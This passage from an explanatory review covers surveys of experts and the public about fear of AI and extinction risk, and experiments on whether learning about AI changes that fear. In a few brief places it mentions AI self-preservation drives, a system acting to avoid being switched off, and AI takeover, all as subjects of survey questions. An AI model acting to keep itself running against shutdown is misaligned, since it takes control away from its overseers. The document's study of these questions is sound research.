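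Field suggests that scepticism about AI risk may come more from not knowing the safety literature than from disagreeing with it. The data are too limited to establish this. On a scale from 1 to 5, safety researchers' agreement that the risks are overstated averaged 1.57, while academics averaged 3.27 and industry professionals 3.57. There were only about ten safety researchers at most, but their answers differed so much from everyone else's that they could account for most of the correlation of −0.23 between familiarity with instrumental convergence and agreement that the risks are overstated. Recalculating the correlation without them would show whether they did.

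Experts may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. About half of the experts expected self-preservation drives to emerge, although most were unfamiliar with the term "instrumental convergence", which covers such drives.

In this survey, 42% of respondents agreed that artificial general intelligence, which Field defined as AI better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, was "too far away to be worth worrying about". Only 27% thought existing methods could produce it. Experts who were calm for this reason in 2024 have much less reason to be calm after the mathematical results of 2026, even if they have learned nothing new about whether people can control such a system.

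### Why experts are calmer

Experts probably fear AI less than the public partly because they understand it better. For example, Pew Research Center found that 40% of the public expected AI to be able to think on its own within 20 years, while 48% of experts thought this unlikely. But knowledge doesn't seem to lower every fear. Experts were less likely than the public to expect AI to lead to fewer jobs overall (39% against 64%), but more likely to expect fewer jobs for lawyers (38% against 23%) and truck drivers (62% against 33%).

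Tully and colleagues found a correlation of −0.11 between tested knowledge and fear, which allows a rough check on how much of the gap between experts and the public knowledge could explain. The gap between the 35% of the public and the 20% of experts who expected major harm is a little under half a standard deviation. If each additional standard deviation of knowledge lowered fear by 0.11 standard deviations, experts would have to be about four standard deviations more knowledgeable than the average adult to account for it. Only about one person in 30,000 is that far above average. AI researchers may be that rare, so knowledge could just about explain the whole gap, but only if the entire correlation is an effect of knowledge and nothing else about researchers makes them calmer.

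Career choice very likely helps explain the gap between AI experts and the public. Someone who finds AI exciting is more likely to spend years studying it than someone who finds it sinister, and would have been less worried than average before starting. Male experts were less concerned than female experts, but the large share of men among the experts is not the main reason for the gap. McClain and colleagues found that only 24% of the women among the experts were more concerned than excited, compared with 55% of women in the public.

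Self-selection can also make a group more worried, as it probably did with Field's safety researchers. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), people who chose to attend a Harvard event gave a mean of 50.5%, compared with researchers' 16.2% on a similar question. Worried researchers may also have been keener to take part in the 2023 survey, but Grace and colleagues kept the invitations vague, and only 10% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of machines smarter than people.

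Money and careers could also make experts calm, since people dislike thinking that their work may do terrible harm. Most experts (76%) said AI was more likely to benefit than harm them personally. But if pay were the main reason for their calm, researchers at companies should be much calmer than those at universities. In the 2023 survey, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in both groups. In Pew's survey, 63% of company experts and 55% of university experts expected AI to be good for the country, compared with 17% of the public. Where experts work seems to matter more for their trust in companies, as 39% of company experts and 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to act responsibly.

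This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of financial interest, because university researchers also depend on grants and on interest in AI, and many students hope for jobs at AI companies. People in industry were also only 61% as likely as the average researcher to answer the 2023 survey. Still, people who work in AI can be afraid of it. Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* that a researcher at OpenAI reportedly put the risk of extinction within three years at 70% without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

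The remaining explanation is that researchers know their own specialty but not the arguments about risk. A person can spend a career improving image recognition without ever asking what a system that plans for itself would do to avoid being switched off. In the 2023 survey, researchers who had thought a lot about the question gave a median of 9%, compared with 5% for those who had thought little about it. But worried people probably think about it more, so thinking about it may not have caused the worry.

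Grace and colleagues also showed some researchers a summary of Stuart Russell's argument that an advanced AI gives people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want. Of these researchers, 54% said it pointed to a very important problem or one of the most important in the field, though most did not think it more valuable to work on now than other problems. Narrow expertise cannot explain every calm expert, however, because Yann LeCun has debated such arguments in public for years and rejects them.

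### What would separate the explanations

All these surveys questioned people only once, after they had become experts. To tell the explanations apart, researchers would have to follow people over time or randomly assign them to different treatments, and ask them about takeover and jobs separately.

| Explanation | Study that could test it | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Better knowledge | Assign students at random to a technical AI course that leaves out the debate about risk | Students who take the course become less afraid of a takeover than those who don't |
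| Self-selection | Survey students before they choose a field, then again years later | Future AI researchers were already calmer at the start |
| Financial or career interest | Follow researchers as they move between companies, universities and other fields | Their estimates of the risk change after they change jobs, but not before |
| Narrow expertise | Assign researchers at random to study the main arguments about risk and the replies to them | Those who study the arguments become more worried than those who don't |

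Field's experiment with short readings resembled the last of these studies and found no clear effect, but it included none of the replies. More than one explanation could be right. For example, a technical course might reduce students' fear while a course on the arguments increased it, in which case the effect of "understanding AI" would depend on which course people took.

### What disagreement among experts implies

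Experts who agree about how a current model works can still disagree about whether a much more capable one will have its own goals and whether people will be able to switch it off. Fear of an AI takeover is mostly about systems that nobody has built yet, and knowing how today's systems work is only limited help in predicting those.

The disagreement also means that expertise does not guarantee the right amount of fear. If one researcher puts the chance of extinction at 1% and another at 50%, at least one of them is badly wrong, though both know far more about AI than almost everyone else. The public therefore can't treat an expert's calm or alarm as proof of how dangerous AI is.

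Many researchers nevertheless believe something like the deficit model. In the 2023 survey, 55% said people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. They may be right about many of those concerns. But in the same survey, between 41% and 51% of researchers, depending on the question's wording, put the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment at 10% or more. If learning about AI led the public to hold the same opinions as the researchers, more than two in five people would still put the risk at 10% or more.

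## What happens to fear when people are taught about AI

Many AI researchers think people fear AI because they misunderstand it. If so, teaching people about AI should reduce their fear. *AI literacy and AI anxiety in nursing students* calls for studies that teach people about AI and measure the effect. Researchers have now done a number of such studies, but few asked participants about AI taking over from humans.

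### What a comparison group adds

In the simplest such study, the same people answer a questionnaire before and after a lesson. Researchers compare each person with their earlier self, so the result can't be explained by calm people having known more to begin with. But answers can also change for reasons other than the lesson. *Empowering nursing students during AI era* (2026), which evaluates a ten-session course, names two: outside events, such as alarming news, and changes that would have come with time anyway. Students may also guess which answers their teacher wants.

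A comparison group that skips the lesson shows how much would have changed without it. If average anxiety falls from 4.5 to 3.6 in a class that takes a course, and from 4.5 to 4.2 in a similar class that doesn't, the course accounts for about 0.6 points of the 0.9-point fall. In *Thinking Like a Scientist* (2025), a study of interactive lessons, people who took one about language models rated their own AI literacy higher afterwards (3.77, up from 3.56), but ratings also rose significantly in a control group that did not get the interactive version.

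Assigning people to the lesson at random is better still, but it doesn't stop them from trying to please the researcher. Most randomised studies of AI teaching have tested lessons lasting only a few minutes, because these are much easier to arrange than a randomised course.

### Courses and hands-on use

The largest fall in anxiety comes from a module for undergraduate nursing students. LaGore and colleagues gave 112 students videos, articles, a presentation and an assignment that used ChatGPT. Their average AI anxiety fell from 4.45 to 3.58, about two-thirds of a standard deviation. If the scores followed a bell curve, the average student finished the module less anxious than about three-quarters of the class had been at the start.

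The fall is too large to be due to chance, but the researchers had no comparison group, so some of it may have come from students growing used to the subject or wanting to give the right answer. The overall anxiety score also doesn't show which fears fell. The module gave students practice in using AI, so it may have eased their worry about learning to use it without changing their other fears.

Two other courses had no clear effect. Sat (2025), in *The impact of AI integration in project preparation in education course*, followed 34 trainee teachers in Türkiye through a 14-week course in which they used AI tools at every stage of a research project. Their total anxiety score did not change significantly, nor did any of its four subscores, including the one that covers machines getting out of control. With 34 students, Sat could reliably detect only changes of about half a standard deviation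 or more, so the study would probably have detected a fall like the nursing students' but could easily have missed a smaller one.

Alan, Büyük and Çavuş Alan (2026), in *From Tradition to Future in Veterinary Public Health Education*, expected ChatGPT to make 60 Turkish veterinary students less anxious. The students' average anxiety score, on a scale from 16 to 80, went from 43.7 to 42.3, which could easily be chance. But the lesson was about bacteria in hamburgers and kebabs, and nobody explained how ChatGPT worked. After a 20-minute lecture, a researcher typed four food safety questions into ChatGPT and projected the answers on a screen. All but two of the students had already used AI. They may also have had little fear about jobs to begin with, since 63% disagreed that AI would reduce the need for veterinarians.

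The nursing module was about AI, whereas the other two courses used AI to teach something else. That may be why only the nursing students became calmer, but the courses also differed in length, country and profession.

*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised experiment with 220 participants in April 2023, when many people had never tried a chatbot. Participants who had a short conversation with one were less afraid of the chatbot and enjoyed it more than those who did not. They were also less afraid of AI in familiar, concrete uses such as medicine. Their fear of AI in more abstract or speculative areas did not fall, and their hopes for what AI could do for society did not rise.

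Therapists reduced computer anxiety by getting people used to computers. Similarly, a person who tries a chatbot can see that it is harmless and often useful, but learns little from it about later, more capable systems.

Other short encounters with AI have also changed general opinions little. In *Attitudes towards AI counseling*, 110 people chatted with a counselling program that half of them believed was human. Neither group's positive or negative attitudes to AI changed significantly. *Design and evaluation of FEBS Education and Training Academy module* (2026) describes a hands-on workshop after which 12 life-science teachers felt more confident about using AI in their work, but their already favourable attitudes changed little.

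Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano came closest to testing whether using AI affects fear of a takeover. In June 2023 they randomly assigned some of 402 Americans to use a chatbot for at least ten minutes, then asked everyone about statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that most people disagreed with this statement. Neither that article nor the abstract of the study, *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, mentions a difference between those who used the chatbot and those who didn't, so there was probably no large one.

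Training at work may also reduce only some fears of AI. In *Nurses' AI training acceptance and tool usage* (2026), nurses who had taken AI training were less anxious than other nurses about learning to use AI, losing jobs to it and meeting humanlike machines. The two groups did not differ significantly on the score that covers misuse and loss of control. Nurses who used AI tools scored lower on all four fears. However, calmer nurses may have been readier to take the training or use the tools, so these differences don't prove that either one reduced fear.

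### Explaining how AI works

For *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), Chen, Kim and colleagues randomly assigned 470 American adults with no special knowledge of AI to watch one of three videos, each under five minutes long, or no video. All three videos explained how language models learn from data. One then described how the models produce text, one presented them as tools, and one presented them as possible companions.

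People who watched the video about how language models work felt more positive about them than people who watched nothing (4.98 versus 4.48 on a seven-point scale). This is good evidence that a short technical explanation can make people feel warmer towards the technology, though people can feel positive about chatbots and still fear AI.

The mechanism video may have worked by making language models seem easier to manage, since people who watched it were more confident that they could get a model to do what they wanted. It made no detectable difference to what people thought the models could feel, want or remember, so it did not work by persuading them that a model has no mind. People who had not seen the companion video already rated the models' emotional capacities at about 1.6 out of 7, which left little to correct.

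The companion video led its viewers to credit the models with more thoughts and emotions than everyone else did. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that describing AI in human terms may make speculative AI agents more vivid to people, but says researchers still need to test this. If so, a friendly introduction to AI could make some people more afraid of what it might want.

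*Experiential Versus Instructional Approaches for Eliciting Metacognitive Awareness in AI-Assisted Learning* (2026) compares teaching people about AI with letting them try it. Attitudes to AI improved by 0.27 points among 62 people who received instruction, and by 0.13 among 66 who learned by experience. Only the larger change was statistically significant. The 0.14-point difference between the two improvements may be due to chance, so these results don't establish that instruction works better.

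### The talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 about 180 people attended a public event at Harvard about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nate Soares, who co-wrote the book, spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches in Harvard's physics department, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising objections he had gathered from colleagues and others. One was that language models may be better placed to interpret human goals and values because they learn from human writing. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

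Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event, and published the results as *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. They adapted the question about extinction from the 2023 survey of AI researchers, but told people to assume that companies went ahead largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and the researchers calculated averages from the middle of each range. Among the 89 people whose two answers they could match, the mean rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median answer moved from 40–60% to 60–80%. Most people (54) didn't change their answer, while 29 raised it and six lowered it.

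How much people moved depended on how much they had already heard about the subject:

| Familiarity before the event | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own description | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

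The obvious explanation is that newcomers were hearing the arguments for the first time, while the others had already made up their minds about them. Kestin and Soares suggest that the experts may also have been better able to weigh the objections. However, only two experts changed their answers, and two people could easily move the same way by chance. The researchers also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people who had just learned a lot might have underestimated how much they knew before. That would exaggerate the pattern.

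The audience was self-selected, and the study had no comparison group, such as a similar audience at a different talk. Although the answers were anonymous, people who had just spent an hour on the case for alarm may have felt they ought to give a higher number. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left unconvinced. Soares also co-wrote the study, so he was helping to measure the effect of his own talk.

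The result is still plausible, since a practised speaker would be expected to persuade at least some of the audience. The event shows that people can learn more about AI risk and become more worried, which the deficit model does not predict. It doesn't show that learning about the risk always has this effect, because an hour with Yann LeCun might have left the same audience less worried.

### Headlines and short readings

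Randomised experiments on the same question have given participants much less information about AI. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three, run between February and June 2024. Participants read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a catastrophic risk, its present harms or its benefits. A control group read none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that they would differ in content but not in tone.

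The catastrophic headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. The effect was modest, but people saw only five headlines. When people in the third experiment used a ten-point scale, the rise was 0.31, and it was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for the number of tests they had run.

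The evidence that such stories don't distract people from present harms was more mixed. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower out of ten, a difference that just missed statistical significance after correction. In the third and largest experiment, the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, so the earlier drop was probably chance. Whatever they had read, people thought AI was more likely to cause bias, misinformation and job losses than a catastrophe.

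In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, the campaigners Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that public concern grows when messages are about jobs, relationships and mental health, but that talk of extinction has not produced lasting public action. A course that covered only these present harms might therefore make students more worried about AI without changing their fear of a takeover.

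Severin Field's experts were harder to persuade, and their opinions hardly changed after a short reading. The warnings he gave them were an excerpt by Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's essay from 2000, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The experts found Russell's the most convincing. Field suggests that people may be defensive about their views. Some experts had specific objections, and one complained that a reading extended a trend line "naively". With about 22 people per reading, the experiment could reliably detect only differences larger than 0.8 standard deviations.

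Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies disappears when they are grouped by what people learned:

| What people learned | Study | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How to use AI | Schmidt and colleagues | Yes | Less fear of the chatbot and of concrete uses, but not of speculative ones |
| How to use AI | Sat | No | No clear change in anxiety |
| About AI, with practice | LaGore and colleagues | No | Much less anxiety overall |
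| How AI works | Chen and colleagues | Yes | Warmer feelings; no measure of fear |
| Why AI may be dangerous | Kestin and Soares | No | Higher estimates of the risk |
| Why AI may be dangerous | Hoes and Gilardi | Yes | Slightly higher ratings of the risk |
| Why AI may be dangerous | Field | Yes | No clear change |

Practice using AI and technical explanations of it tend to make people more comfortable with the AI they have, while arguments about danger tend to raise their estimates of what later AI might do. A course that included all three might leave a student happy to use a chatbot but more worried about later AI, and a single anxiety score could then show no change.

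### Whether the changes last, and whether people know more

Most of these researchers questioned people as soon as the teaching ended, so they can't say how long the effects lasted. But the psychologists who treated computer anxiety in the 1990s examined some of their students again after six months.

In the Harvard survey, people who had read a great deal about AI risk gave much the same estimates before the event as people who had read a little. If a first encounter with the arguments permanently raised people's estimates by 12 points, the well-read should have arrived with higher estimates than the newcomers. Perhaps the effect fades, people who keep reading come across good replies, or the well-read were calmer to begin with. A second survey of the newcomers a few months later would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

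The true risk is unknown, so nobody can check whether the audience's estimates became more accurate. Researchers can test whether people understand AI better, but the result may depend on which test they use. In *AI Literacy Assessment Revisited* (2025), trainees in a robotics programme, some of them from the US Navy, did significantly better on quizzes about each unit of their AI training, but not on two broader tests of AI literacy. The groups were small, so the tests may have missed some improvement. Still, students can learn the material in a course without gaining much general understanding of AI.

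Teaching people about AI raises their confidence more easily than their understanding. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, people who watched any of the videos were more confident in their judgements of what language models can think and feel than people who watched none. But the companion video led its viewers to different judgements from the other two, so the videos can't all have made people better informed. At Harvard, confidence also rose after about an hour on the subject, most of all among people who had known little before.

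What people do with AI is better evidence of understanding. In August 2025 Chen and colleagues repeated their experiment with 604 people, who also had to answer factual questions with help from a chatbot. Some of the chatbot's answers contradicted themselves, and people who had watched the video about the mechanism were less likely to rely on those answers. The people who talked to a chatbot in April 2023 became less afraid of it but more critical of its abilities, so losing some fear did not lead them to trust it too much.
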